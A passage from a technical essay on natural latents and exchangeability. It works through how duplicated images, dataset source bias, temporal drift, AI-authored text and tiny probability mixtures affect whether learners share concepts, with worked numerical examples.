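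It also affects which observers can translate their concepts, because the theorem by Wentworth and Lorell requires them to make the same predictions. If Alice learned from the countryside photographs and Bob from the city ones, they predict the next image differently, so the theorem doesn't apply to whole images. It could still apply to the animal's features alone, if Alice and Bob agree on those and treat the background separately. But they would first have to decide which features belong to the animal.

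### Tyres, trees and wallpapers

Exchangeability can't help to choose the pool by showing which photographs belong together, because any finite list becomes exchangeable when someone puts it in random order. *Formal construction of some exchangeable structures* (2023) gives a more general result: if n different positions are picked at random from any list of m items, the items in those positions form an exchangeable sequence, however the m items depend on one another.

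A shuffled list of 200 photographs of tyres, 200 of trees and 200 of wallpapers is exchangeable, although few people would call its members one kind of thing. The photographs differ widely, but someone who doesn't know which ones show tyres has the same expectations about each of them. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to treating schools as exchangeable because records showed that they differed widely. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) replies that he mistook "exchangeable" for "identical".

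Like the shuffled collection of 500 cats and 500 dogs, the list is exchangeable only as a finite sequence, because finding a tyre at one position makes a tyre slightly less likely at every other position. A shuffled pool of 600 dog photographs has the same limitation, so this doesn't distinguish a natural class from an arbitrary one. The dependence weakens as either pool grows.

With 200,000 photographs of each kind, an observer who doesn't know the mixture can estimate it from a random block of 1,000. The share of tyres in the block has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, about the same as the share of grass in the dog photographs. Given the mixture and the properties of each kind, the blocks are almost independent. The mixed pool has a natural latent over blocks, and it is as good as the one for dogs. (An observer who knows either pool in full already knows the latent's value,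 so for that observer the only natural latent over small blocks is the empty one.)

Exchangeability is an assumption about a pool already chosen, so it can't justify the choice. Rougier writes that treating a population as exchangeable means choosing to ignore everything about it except the values collected in the sample. He regards this as a decision, often expedient and sometimes fair, rather than a discovery about the population.

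Lindley and Novick consider finding the right population a major task of inference and show that the data alone can't identify it. In their example, 40 patients receive a treatment and 40 do not. Half of the treated patients recover, compared with 40% of the untreated. But among men and women separately, the recovery rate is 10 percentage points higher without treatment. These rates are consistent with recovery in 18 of 30 treated men, 7 of 10 untreated men, 2 of 10 treated women and 9 of 30 untreated women. The treatment looks good overall because doctors gave it mostly to men, who recover more often anyway. Lindley and Novick would not treat a new patient of unknown sex.

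They then apply the same numbers to a different example. The patients become plants, the treatment becomes a white variety, recovery becomes a high yield, and men and women become tall and short plants. Now the white variety seems the better one to plant, presumably because it makes more of the plants grow tall. The sensible comparison is within each sex for the patients and over the whole pool for the plants, and this difference comes from knowledge about patients and plants that the tables don't contain.

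### The label and the parameters

The dog example involves two latents, and the arbitrary pool lacks only the first. The first is the label of a single thing, such as "dog". Its parts are the features of that thing, and it explains why a certain kind of muzzle goes with a certain kind of bark. The second is the set of parameters of a class, such as the share of dogs with floppy ears. Its parts are blocks of things with the same label. De Finetti's theorem supplies the parameters once a pool is given, but the label would be the reason to collect that pool.

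Suppose that half of a set of photographs are labeled "dog" and half "cat", and that each of ten features appears in 90% of the dogs and 10% of the cats, independently given the label. If we split the features into two groups of five, the label mediates exactly between the groups. Either group leaves only 0.043 bits of uncertainty about the label, and guessing the label from the majority of a group's five features is wrong in 0.9% of cases. The label is therefore a very good natural latent over the features of one photograph.

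One photograph of a dog provides only 0.28 bits about the share of dogs with a given feature, if every share seemed equally likely beforehand. If the share is 90%, 1,000 photographs determine it to within about a percentage point. An observer who has learned from earlier photographs which features go together can recognise a dog from one photograph, even with almost no idea of how common each feature is in dogs.

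The label "tyre, tree or wallpaper" fails this test because it doesn't make the two halves of the features independent. If either half is enough to tell the three kinds apart, then even given that a photograph has this label, the halves still share log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of information about which kind it is.

The label "dog" can fail in the same way. If a pool contains ten equally common breeds, and the breed can be identified from either half of the features, the two halves still share log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits given that the animal is a dog. By this measure, "dog" is a worse label than the arbitrary list, and the breeds are the natural labels.

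We can recover the concept of a dog by taking the breeds as parts. Any one breed has roughly the features common to all dogs, since spaniels and terriers both have four legs and nearly the same DNA, whereas we can learn almost nothing about trees from tyres. We miss this difference if we divide the mixed pool into random blocks, because every block contains all three kinds and so agrees with the others. When we sort the pool by kind, rubber appears in every photograph of one block and in no photograph of the other two.

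The two latents also answer most of an objection by Adragna, who worries that a dataset has far too many natural latents for any AI system to learn. Every subset of the dogs has one, and a collection of 1,000 dogs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. The grey dogs with three legs, for example, share the properties of dogs plus greyness and a missing leg. Every subset has parameters, but membership in a subset is rarely a latent over the features of a single dog. Someone who can see neither a dog's legs nor its coat can hardly tell whether it belongs to the grey three-legged ones, because greyness and a missing leg predict almost nothing else. Requiring that many separate features reveal the label excludes nearly all the subsets, but leaves breeds and perhaps puppies, which differ from adult dogs in many ways.

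### Dogs defined by a pool of dogs

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a word such as "dog" should refer to a natural latent. People who have seen different dogs still mostly agree on what the word means, so each of them must be able to estimate its meaning from a typical set of dogs, which is the redundancy condition. If a natural latent exists and the meaning is as informative as this condition allows, then the meaning is a natural latent. The problem of circularity returns here, because the meaning of "dog" also determines what goes into the sets.

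They reply that clustering algorithms are circular in the same way but still work. For example, an algorithm might have to divide six animals weighing 3, 4, 5, 24, 30 and 36 kg into two groups.

1. It starts with two arbitrary centres, say 3 and 4 kg, and assigns each animal to the nearer one. The groups are {3} and {4, 5, 24, 30, 36}.
2. It moves each centre to the average of its group, which gives 3 and 19.8 kg.
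3. It assigns the animals again. The groups are now {3, 4, 5} and {24, 30, 36}, with averages of 4 and 30 kg.
4. Another round changes nothing, so it stops.

The result is the same whichever two weights are the starting centres. The algorithm never received a definition of "cat" or "dog", although membership and the averages depend on each other. So the reply answers the objection that such definitions are empty.

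The idea that kinds are clusters is much older than clustering algorithms. Philosophers often date it to the late twentieth century, but Ward (2023), in *William Whewell, Cluster Theorist of Kinds*, finds it in the work of Whewell, who died in 1866. Whether the algorithms find natural kinds is in dispute. According to *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment on an exchange in *Philosophy & Technology*, David Watson claimed that some algorithms can identify some natural kinds, and Tom Sterkenburg replied that no general guarantees are possible. Watson answered that he had only meant that clustering, or something very much like it, is an essential part of any effort to identify them. The theory of natural latents needs a stronger claim, because two observers can translate their concepts only if their clusters match, and using clustering doesn't guarantee that they will.

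Whether the clusters match depends on the choice of features, such as the animals' weight in the example. Wentworth and Lorell expect this choice to matter little, and they propose looking for clusters that remain when the features change.

Choosing the two groups with the least variation inside them is a plausible way to separate two species when the data describe the animals themselves, but with photographs it can separate the settings instead. Suppose each image has 25 yes-or-no features. Five describe the animal, and each appears in 90% of images of one species and 10% of images of the other. Twenty describe the scene, such as sky, grass or furniture, and each appears in 90% of outdoor images and 10% of indoor ones, or the reverse. Both species and both settings are equally common, and species is independent of setting. Each feature has a variance of 0.25 over the whole collection and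 0.09 within a group that shares its cause, so a split reduces the variance by 0.16 for each feature it explains. Splitting by species reduces the total variance by 5 × 0.16 = 0.8, while splitting by setting reduces it by 20 × 0.16 = 3.2, so the algorithm separates outdoor from indoor photographs.

Using only 15 of the 25 features doesn't help. Any 15 include at least ten scene features and at most five animal features, so the split by setting always removes at least 1.6 and the split by species at most 0.8. The most robust clusters in the collection therefore reflect where the pets were photographed. Asking for four groups would solve the problem here, since the best four are dogs outdoors, dogs indoors, cats outdoors and cats indoors. But someone would then have to recognise that two of the groups are both dogs, and using only the animal features would have been simpler.

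The setting of a photograph is also a real latent, and a good one over the features of the scene. The algorithm is not mistaken to find it, even if someone wanted the concept of a dog. A different set of features would yield that concept, so for photographs the choice of features determines which latent the algorithm finds.

The choice of features is usually not arbitrary. One commenter on the dog example points out that a child who learns the word "dog" from a handful of examples already has concepts of animals, heads, eyes and legs, and needs to notice only how dogs differ from other mammals. On this account, the features are themselves latents that the learner found earlier from simpler features, and so on down to the eye or the camera, where nobody chooses the features. The account is attractive, but exchangeability doesn't establish it, because it is a claim about how learning proceeds.

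The commenter who objected to Wentworth that someone must choose the features would prefer a theory that doesn't start from dogs. Thermodynamics began with the observation that heat moves things and only later arrived at its abstractions. The commenter suggests defining abstractions by what the information lets someone do. For example, a gear's rotation is worth knowing because pressing on one tooth turns the whole gear. This criterion could separate a dog's legs from the grass for someone who has to catch the dog, but it would make the concept depend on what the observer wants, which the theory of natural latents is meant to avoid.

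Datasets also weaken another of Wentworth and Lorell's arguments. They note that people can change the clusters in the world by building new things, such as vehicles halfway between minivans and pickup trucks, but not by labelling the same vehicles differently. This makes the clusters a fact about the environment. But two people assembling datasets can give the same learner different clusters from the same vehicles by keeping different photographs.

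Photographs also lack motion, which helps to separate an object from its surroundings. Wentworth and Lorell describe a wooden chair as a single thing because all its parts move together. The position and orientation of any one part reveal those of the rest, and the shape stays the same over time. A dog is less rigid, but when it runs, its legs move with it and the grass stays in place. An observer can therefore separate the dog from the scene by comparing frames of a film. Unrelated photographs each show only one moment, so a learner must find that division through its choice of features or from how the animals and backgrounds vary across the pool of images.

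## How real training data break exchangeability

The pools of dog photographs in the examples so far were exchangeable because the samples were drawn at random from one very large collection. Builders of real training sets gather what they can from web pages, photo-sharing sites and archives, and their samples include copies, come from distinct sources and change over the years. Each of these defects violates a different condition of the theory, and the effect ranges from a fraction of a bit to billions of bits.

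### The same photograph in two blocks

Suppose two blocks of 1,000 photographs are independent given the general properties of the pool, except that one photograph appears in both. Suppose also that each photograph carries a million bits of detail beyond those properties, about the size of a 125-kilobyte image file.

Someone who has seen block A can describe the copied photograph in block B by stating which of A's 1,000 photographs it is and where it sits in B. Each of these takes about 10 bits, so seeing A saves them 999,980 bits. This is the information that the blocks share given the general properties, so it is the mediation error. Leaving out the share of photographs with grass gave a mediation error of only about 3.9 bits.

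Even rare copies can cause large errors. Suppose that a pool of a million photographs contains 10,000 that occur twice. For any given pair of copies, the chance that two random blocks of 1,000 contain one copy each is 2 in a million, so the blocks share a photograph about 2% of the time. Each shared photograph adds about a million bits of error, so the average error is about 20,000 bits. If the blocks are the two halves of the pool, they share about 5,000 photographs, and the error is about 5 billion bits.

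An observer could add the copied photograph to the latent. This works well for two blocks, because someone who sees one block has on average about 0.34 bits of uncertainty about whether it shares a photograph with the other and, if so, which one. Both blocks reveal the copied photograph, so the theorem that any mediator determines any redundant variable implies that any latent mediating between them must determine it. Unfortunately, this means a neural network that mediated between them would have to store the photograph. But a third block normally doesn't contain the copy, so nobody could recover this latent from it.

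The number of copies also matters. A logo that makes up 1% of the pool appears about ten times in a block of 1,000, and only one block in about 23,000 lacks it. Like grass, it is a general property of the pool and belongs in the directing distribution. An image that makes up 0.1% of the pool is harder to handle, because 37% of blocks don't contain it. Including it in the latent gives a redundancy error of about 370,000 bits, while leaving it out gives a mediation error of about 400,000 bits, because two blocks both contain it 40% of the time.

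Removing exact duplicates of a file is easy, but it misses resized or recompressed copies. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"*, a post from June 2026, gives a small example of the problem. Alice holds a random bit, and Bob holds a copy that has a 1% chance of having been replaced by a fresh random bit. This chance lowers their mutual information only from 1 bit to 0.955 bits, but it lowers the information that both can extract with certainty from 1 bit to zero. By the same arithmetic, a million-bit file and a copy with 1% of its bits replaced this way share about 955,000 bits, although a program that looks for identical files finds no match.

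### Which collection did this image come from?

Copies tie individual samples together. Sources do the same for whole groups, because photographs from one website share features that photographs from elsewhere lack.

In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros proposed a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a program guesses which dataset an image came from. Liu and He (2024) repeated it in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* with much larger datasets, which their builders had meant to be diverse. These included YFCC, with 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, with 12 million captioned images from the internet; and DataComp, with a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

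Liu and He trained a neural network on a million images from each of three collections and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It identified the right collection 84.7% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty volunteers, all machine-learning researchers, averaged 45.4% even though they could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked. Neural networks were also more than 62% accurate for all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, and more than 80% accurate for 16 of them.

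As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. When the sets were small, the network reached 100% on the training images by memorising them, but scored about 33%, or chance, on new images. Random sets from one pool are exchangeable, so they lack the systematic differences that let a network tell real collections apart.

An accuracy of 84.7% also gives a lower bound on how much information one image carries about its source. If all three collections are equally likely, the source has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of entropy. By Fano's inequality, a network that is wrong 15.3% of the time leaves at most 0.77 bits of uncertainty, so a single image carries at least 0.81 bits about its source. If the network is equally accurate on each collection and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 11 images from one collection is wrong less than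 once in 300 cases. The source is therefore close to a strongly redundant variable over small groups of images from the same collection, but images from elsewhere don't share its value.

A network can learn features that identify an image's source without being trained to identify it. Liu and He trained a network to fill in hidden parts of images, without labels, and then fitted a linear classifier to its internal features. The classifier identified the collection each image came from with 78.4% accuracy. Accuracy was still 76.2% when the network had been trained on a different collection, so features learned for other purposes already contain most of this information.

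Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute what the network recognises. Typical image size differs among the three collections, and all images are resized to 224 × 224 pixels before a network receives them. Resizing leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou generated meaningless textures at two sizes and gave them to networks that had learned the task on real photographs. One network assigned 808 of 1,000 textures of 100 × 100 pixels to DataComp, where that size is common. It assigned 510 of 1,000 textures of 640 × 640 pixels to CC, where that size is more common.

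In another test, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each photograph, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these difference images reached 88% to 89% accuracy, compared with 84% to 87% for networks trained on the photographs themselves. When they instead shrank every photograph to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to the standard size, accuracy dropped to about 70%.

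Liu and He had considered such traces and tried to rule them out by adding noise, blurring the images and reducing their resolution. Accuracy fell but stayed high, for example 78.4% at 64 × 64 pixels. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that these treatments remove colour and compression traces but not the traces of resizing, which seems right given their textures.

They also claim that the contents of the collections barely differ. They converted the images into features from DINOv2, a network trained to ignore cropping and changes of scale, and clustered the features into three groups. The groups matched the three collections with an accuracy of 46.95%, compared with 81.8% for the same method on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object. This is weaker evidence, because clustering finds whatever varies most, which need not be the source, as in the earlier example of pets photographed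 indoors and outdoors. A linear classifier on the same DINOv2 features identified the collection with 66.9% accuracy, although it too may have used remaining traces of size.

Either kind of signal means that images from different collections have different distributions, so the dispute makes no difference to exchangeability. It does affect which latent an observer finds. A network that receives raw pixels can use traces of resizing as a shared property of thousands of images, while a person viewing those images on a screen doesn't notice the traces.

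The differences also affect predictions. Liu and He trained networks on one collection at a time to match two altered versions of the same image, then measured the error on every collection. A network trained on YFCC had an error of 1.76 on new YFCC images and 2.76 on images from LAION, another collection built from Common Crawl. The theorem about translation therefore doesn't cover two networks trained on different collections, just as it doesn't cover Alice and Bob with their photographs from the countryside and the city. Training on an equal mixture of all six collections, with the same total number of images, gave the lowest average error.

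Smaller sources behave more like copies. If a pool contains an album of 50 wedding photographs, each random half of the pool contains about 25 of them, so both halves show what the couple look like. Small random blocks usually contain none of the photographs.

### Betting against exchangeability

The order of the samples can also contain information, for example when handwriting, cameras or slang change over time. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues at Royal Holloway, University of London, have developed tests for such changes that run as samples arrive. Such a test works like betting that the sequence is not exchangeable.

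In *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012), Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues applied the method to 9,298 handwritten digits that the US Postal Service had collected from zip codes. Each digit is a 16 × 16 pixel greyscale image labelled from 0 to 9. The test repeats four steps for every new digit.

1. It gives each digit so far a *strangeness score*, which is the distance to the nearest digit with the same label divided by the distance to the nearest digit with a different label. A 7 that looks like a 1 gets a high score.
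2. It calculates a number p, which is roughly the share of digits so far that are at least as strange as the new one. A random number settles ties.
3. It multiplies the gambler's capital, which starts at 1, by f(p), where f is a betting function whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is exactly 1.
4. It adds the new digit to the collection and goes on to the next.

If the digits are exchangeable, the newest one is equally likely to have any rank, so p is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of all earlier values. The expected capital after each step then equals the capital before it, so the bet is fair and the capital is a *martingale*. By Ville's inequality, the capital in a fair bet, if it can never go below zero, has a probability of at most 1/C of ever reaching C times its starting value. Reaching 100 times the starting capital is therefore evidence against exchangeability at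 the 1% level, no matter when the observer decides to stop.

One betting function is f(p) = 1/(2√p), which multiplies the capital by 5 if p = 0.01, leaves it unchanged if p = 0.25 and halves it if p = 1. While the digits are exchangeable, the capital typically shrinks by about 18% per digit, since rare large wins balance frequent small losses. Suppose handwriting then changes, so that a tenth of new digits rank among the strangest 1% and half rank among the strangest 25%. The capital then typically grows by about 36% per digit and passes 100 after about 15 digits. The growth eventually stops because digits in the new style gradually join those used for comparison, and the style no longer looks strange.

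Fedorova and colleagues averaged over a family of such functions. With the digits in their original order, the final capital was 2.0 × 10¹⁰. An exchangeable sequence has a probability of at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of reaching this figure. After they shuffled the digits, the capital ended near 0.01.

Another betting function learns from the earlier p-values and bets on any pattern in them. It reached 3.9 × 10⁸ on the digits, less than the fixed family, but it was needed for a collection of satellite data. The fixed functions win only if too many new samples look strange, and they lose if new samples look too typical.

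An older kind of test is run only after all the data are in. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, applied one to the strangeness scores of the same digits and got a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, or 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ with a more sophisticated measure of the distance between two digits. He considers these figures "not particularly useful" because, unlike capital that starts to grow, they don't help anyone decide when to retrain a program that reads digits. He also found decisive evidence against exchangeability in a Brazilian courier company's records of staff absences between 2007 and 2010.

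Growing capital doesn't identify why exchangeability fails. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) separates two possible causes in the digits. The mix of labels may change, so that zeros become more common, or the same digit may start to look different because people write it differently or the post office uses another scanner. Betting on each possibility separately shows which capital grows, and the product of the two capitals is also a valid test of exchangeability. Another possible cause in the data of Fedorova and colleagues is a difference in source, because they placed 7,291 digits from a training set before 2,007 from a test set.

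How much drift damages a latent depends on how far the directing distribution moves. Suppose Alice has unlimited samples from an early period and Bob has unlimited samples from a late one, so each knows the exact share of some feature in their own period. Without drift, the two shares are equal, and their common value is an exact natural latent. With drift, suppose the two shares are jointly normal with correlation ρ below 1. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) shows that no informative latent is then exactly natural. A latent that accounts for all the agreement between Alice and Bob has a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) for one of them.

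At ρ = 0.9 this error is 0.46 bits. It rises towards half a bit as the correlation approaches 1, but falls to zero at exactly 1. So the exact result for two infinite blocks requires no drift at all, and even the slightest drift brings back the half-bit error that finite blocks have. If Alice and Bob accept some mediation error as well, they can reduce the largest of the errors to 0.18 bits, compared with the 1.2 bits that their shares have in common. The error from one drifting quantity is therefore modest, although it adds up over many independent ones.

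### What shuffling hides

Most people shuffle their data before training a network. The betting test can't detect drift after shuffling, because any shuffled list is exchangeable, whatever order the data were in before. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) points out that shuffling makes the samples exchangeable but doesn't make them i.i.d., and that the difference is essential on a finite dataset.

Vovk shows that such a list can arise even from independent samples. If we replace each of 10,000 independent random numbers with 1 when it is at least the median of the others, and with 0 otherwise, we always get exactly 5,000 ones and 5,000 zeros. These labels have the same defect as the shuffled labels of 500 cats and 500 dogs. Keeping the better half of a collection, according to some quality score, also creates labels of this kind ("kept" or "rejected").

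Shuffling hides drift, just as it hid which dog photographs came from the countryside and which from the city. If 60% of the photographs in the first half of a large collection show grass and 80% in the second half, after shuffling about 70% in each half do. An observer can no longer tell that a photograph taken next year is more likely to resemble the later ones.

This averaging does no harm if the aim is to describe the collection itself. Shuffled blocks all reflect the same mixture, and that mixture is the right latent for predicting other samples from the same shuffled list. But it is a mistake to take the latent as a description of the world outside the list, or to assume that a program tested on shuffled samples will do as well on later ones. The USPS digits would look exchangeable to someone who received them shuffled.

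Shuffling makes the problem of copies worse. As with the twin dogs, it splits about half of the pairs between two blocks, even if the copies were next to each other in the original list. It also separates near-copies, photos from one wedding album and pages from one website. The remedy is again to keep samples with the same origin together, if their origin is recorded. Weaker assumptions than exchangeability, which allow reordering only within groups or between similar samples, also preserve the information about which samples belong together.

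### Learners that remember the order

A learner can also treat exchangeable samples unequally. For example, a program might estimate the bias of a coin by starting from a guess and moving it 1% of the way towards each new result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The last 100 flips determine 63% of the estimate, and a flip from 1,000 steps ago has almost no influence. For a fair coin, the estimate typically misses the true bias by 0.035, however long the program runs, while the average of 10,000 flips would typically miss by 0.005.

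If Alice and Bob both run this program on the same 10,000 flips in different random orders, their estimates typically differ by about 0.05. This happens even though the flips are exchangeable, because the program gives recent flips more weight. If it instead moved the guess 1/n of the way toward the nth flip, it would compute the ordinary average, and the order would make no difference.

Training a neural network resembles the first program more than the second in one respect, because each step changes the network in response to the few samples it has just seen. A language model could therefore end up with traces of the order in which it read its training documents. Such traces would be information that no exchangeable model of the documents contains, since under exchangeability a document's position says nothing about its content. Shuffling makes the order uninformative about the documents,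 but each network still trains on one particular order. (The effect of rearranging examples in a prompt is a separate question about networks that have finished training.)

This affects the betting test as well. To make p uniform, the test has to score every digit by the same rule, including the newest, so that reordering the digits only reorders the scores. Fedorova and colleagues do this by recalculating all the scores whenever a digit arrives. A program that scores each sample once, with whatever it has learned so far, doesn't meet this condition. Its early scores are high because it is still learning, so the scores can drift even when the distribution of samples doesn't change. The test can also miss a real change, because a program that adapts quickly to new handwriting keeps its scores low.

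Many researchers have since extended the betting tests, for example to detect when a change occurs. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how far the exchangeability assumption can be relied on when models keep adapting after deployment and monitor themselves using scores they produce.

### Many documents with one author

Text and images made by AI models add a new kind of common cause to a dataset. If one model writes a hundred accounts of a battle, it may repeat the same mistake about the date in most of them, whereas a hundred people make different mistakes. Given the facts about the battle, the human accounts may be nearly independent, but the model's accounts are not, because they also depend on the model.

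Suppose that one model wrote a fifth of the documents in a large pool, and that the fraction of its documents containing a favourite phrase is unknown, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. If the phrase appears in half of the other documents, its overall frequency is between 40% and 60%. A block of 1,000 documents determines this frequency to within about 1.6 percentage points, so two such blocks share about 1.4 bits of information about the model's habit.

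If 200,000 people with independent habits had written the same 200,000 documents, their habits would average out. The overall share would be within a few hundredths of a percentage point of 50%, and two blocks would share almost nothing. The difference comes from the number of independent authors, since the amount of text is the same in both cases.

A pool in which one model wrote many of the documents can still be exchangeable, and the model's habits are then a legitimate part of the directing distribution. A block reveals them as reliably as any other feature of the pool. Shuffling doesn't remove them, because they are in every block. It is a mistake, though, to read the latent as a fact about how people write, or about battles. An observer who learned from documents written before the model existed doesn't have this part of the latent and makes different predictions.

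The problem is older than AI, since textbooks and news agencies have long had a similar influence on what other people write. A model differs in the scale of its influence and in affecting details that no reader looks at. The traces of resizing that Saleknia and Sabokrou found suggest that image generators with a fixed output size could affect such details in their images, even if the pictures were varied.

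### How a tiny mixture changes the latent

The failures so far change what the samples share. A more basic question is how far two observers' predictions can differ before their latents stop matching. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell assume that the observers have the same predictive distribution. Their June 2024 post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, shows that the latents can fail to match even when the distributions are close, as measured by divergence in bits.

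The counterexample combines two simple distributions over a pair of million-bit strings, X₁ and X₂. In the "copying" distribution, X₁ is random and X₂ is identical to it. In the "independent" distribution, the two strings are statistically independent.

Alice believes almost entirely in copying, but gives the independent distribution a probability of 1/2⁵⁰, which is about one in a quadrillion. Bob believes almost entirely in independence, and gives copying a probability of 1/2⁵⁰. Three facts follow:

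- The divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, because each would need about 50 bits of evidence to come round to the other's view.
- For Alice, the string X₁ itself is a natural latent with an error of about a billionth of a bit. The error comes from the small chance that X₂ reveals nothing about it.
- For Bob, the empty latent is natural with an error of about a billionth of a bit, which is the mutual information between the strings under his distribution.

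Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. If the strings have N bits and the small probability is 1/2ᴹ, the errors are about N/2ᴹ and the divergence is about M bits. N can therefore be far larger than M while both errors stay tiny, so no theorem can guarantee that the difference between two natural latents is at most proportional to the divergence between the observers' distributions.

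Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two distributions are intuitively very different. Alice is almost certain that the strings are equal and Bob is almost certain that they aren't, so looking at both strings once would show who is right. A divergence of 50 bits is small only compared with a million bits.

But a variant of the example works even when the observers agree closely about every event. Suppose Alice gives copying a probability of 0.1% and Bob rules it out. Their probabilities for any event then differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. The divergence is 0.0014 bits in one direction but about 1,000 bits in the other. Bob's empty latent is exactly natural for him, but for Alice it leaves about 1,000 bits of mutual information unexplained.

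A better latent removes most of the problem. Let the latent be the shared string if the two strings are equal, and blank otherwise. It mediates almost perfectly, since it determines both strings when they are equal, and the strings are practically independent when they differ. Someone who sees only X₁ knows that the latent is either X₁ or blank, so their uncertainty about it is at most one bit. The table shows the largest error of each latent, in bits, for different probabilities of copying.

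| Probability of copying | Empty latent | X₁ | Shared string or blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2⁵⁰ (Bob) | 0.000000001 | 1,000,000 | less than 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1 |
| 1 − 1/2⁵⁰ (Alice) | 1,000,000 | 0.000000001 | less than 10⁻¹³ |

The latent in the last column is natural for both Alice and Bob, and has smaller errors than either of the latents in the counterexample. The same idea works for any mixture of two distributions that each have a natural latent. An observer can use a latent that records which distribution is true, together with that distribution's natural latent. This adds at most one bit to each redundancy error and nothing to the mediation error.

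One commenter on the post made much the same point informally, saying that people with two incompatible theories of a system keep them separate and try to find out which is right, instead of building concepts from a weighted average. But the construction requires both observers to consider both possibilities. If Bob has never thought of copying, he has no reason to reserve a place for the shared string.

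Other commenters doubted that robustness is desirable at all. A short paper with a decisive experiment may contain few bits, yet it can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Concepts also change abruptly at a phase transition, as a magnet's natural latents do. Both points are fair, but they concern observers who change their minds and don't help Alice and Bob translate between their concepts while they still disagree.

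### Latents that survive mixing

In August 2024 Wentworth and Lorell proved a result about the opposite situation, in which a latent is natural over a mixture and the question is whether it is natural over the ingredients. They wanted to know what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* considers several distributions P₁, …, Pₖ over the same parts and the mixture

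P[X] = α₁P₁[X] + … + αₖPₖ[X],

where the weights α are positive or zero and add up to 1. The mixture describes uncertainty about which distribution produced all the parts together, as when someone doesn't know whether a set of photographs shows cars or apples. It is different from a pool in which each photograph comes from a different source.

The theorem fixes the rule that assigns a latent to the data and varies the weights. If the latent satisfies mediation and redundancy to within ε for all weights, it also does so for each ingredient. This version is trivial, because the weights can include a weight of 1 on a single ingredient. The more useful version requires only that the errors be small at the actual weights and not change when the weights change slightly.

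A commenter's example shows what the condition excludes. Suppose an observer is 99% sure that the photographs show red cars and gives red apples a 1% probability. A latent that describes cars has a small error, but the error becomes large if the observer is instead 99% sure of apples. A latent that describes only redness has a small error in both cases and in all those between. Varying the weights therefore limits the latent to what cars and apples have in common.

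The guarantee is weaker for improbable ingredients. Wentworth and Lorell show that the redundancy error over the mixture is at least the weighted average of the errors over the ingredients. An ingredient with weight α can therefore have an error up to 1/α times the mixture's, or 100 times for a weight of 1%. Alice gives independence a weight of 1/2⁵⁰, so an error of a billionth of a bit over the mixture allows an error of about a million bits under independence. The error of X₁ really is that large when the strings are independent. A small error over a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee a small error on a source that the observer considers very improbable.

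The post on tiny mixtures suggests another remedy, in which an observer builds the latent by resampling each part given all the others. In July 2024 Wentworth and Lorell added a proof that two observers who do this get matching latents, to within a bound that depends on the divergence between their distributions. They call the result mediocre because the bound grows with the number of parts, and they recommend applying the theory to a few parts at a time. This is another reason to divide a dataset into two large blocks instead of many small ones.

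In July 2026, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* identified distributions near a tiny mixture as the remaining hard case for the conjecture about deterministic latents. Lorell's proof a month later covers them too, but it concerns a single distribution, so it doesn't apply to two observers whose predictions differ.

Another comment on the original post questioned whether two real training sets would ever differ as Alice's and Bob's distributions do. Copied photographs could cause such a difference. Suppose Alice learns from the pool in which two blocks of 1,000 share a photograph 2% of the time, and Bob learns from the same pool with the copies removed. Their probabilities for any event in two such blocks differ by at most about 2 percentage points. But under Alice's distribution, Bob's latent leaves about 20,000 bits unexplained. The theorem adds this mediation error to its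 bound, so it can't guarantee that Bob's latent determines even a one-bit concept of Alice's, such as whether most of the photographs show grass.

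## Weaker symmetries, and distance between samples

Copies, differences between sources, and drift over time break exchangeability across a whole dataset, but an observer who knows each sample's origin or date can often still assume part of the symmetry. There are several weaker assumptions of this kind, and under each the samples are still independent given latent variables. There is usually more than one latent variable, though, and different parts of the data give information about different ones.

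### One latent for each group

A sequence is *partially exchangeable* if its joint probability stays the same when samples are swapped within their own group, but not necessarily when they are swapped between groups. For example, if dog photographs are grouped into city and countryside, swapping two city photographs leaves the probability unchanged, but swapping a city photograph with a country one may change it. Bruno de Finetti studied this condition in 1938.

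If every group could go on forever, each has its own directing distribution. Campbell, Syed and colleagues (2023), in *Local exchangeability*, give the formula, which for groups g₁, …, gₙ of the first n samples is

P[X₁ ∈ A₁, …, Xₙ ∈ Aₙ | G] = G_g₁(A₁) × … × G_gₙ(Aₙ).

G stands for all the directing distributions together, which can depend on one another in any way. If they are all equal, the whole sequence is exchangeable. If they are independent, one group provides no information about another.

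The samples are independent given G, so mediation still holds. Redundancy depends on how the samples are divided into blocks. If each block contains half of every group, with group labels, then large blocks reveal every directing distribution, and G as a whole is the natural latent. If each block is a single group, it reveals only that group's directing distribution, and the blocks share only what the groups have in common.

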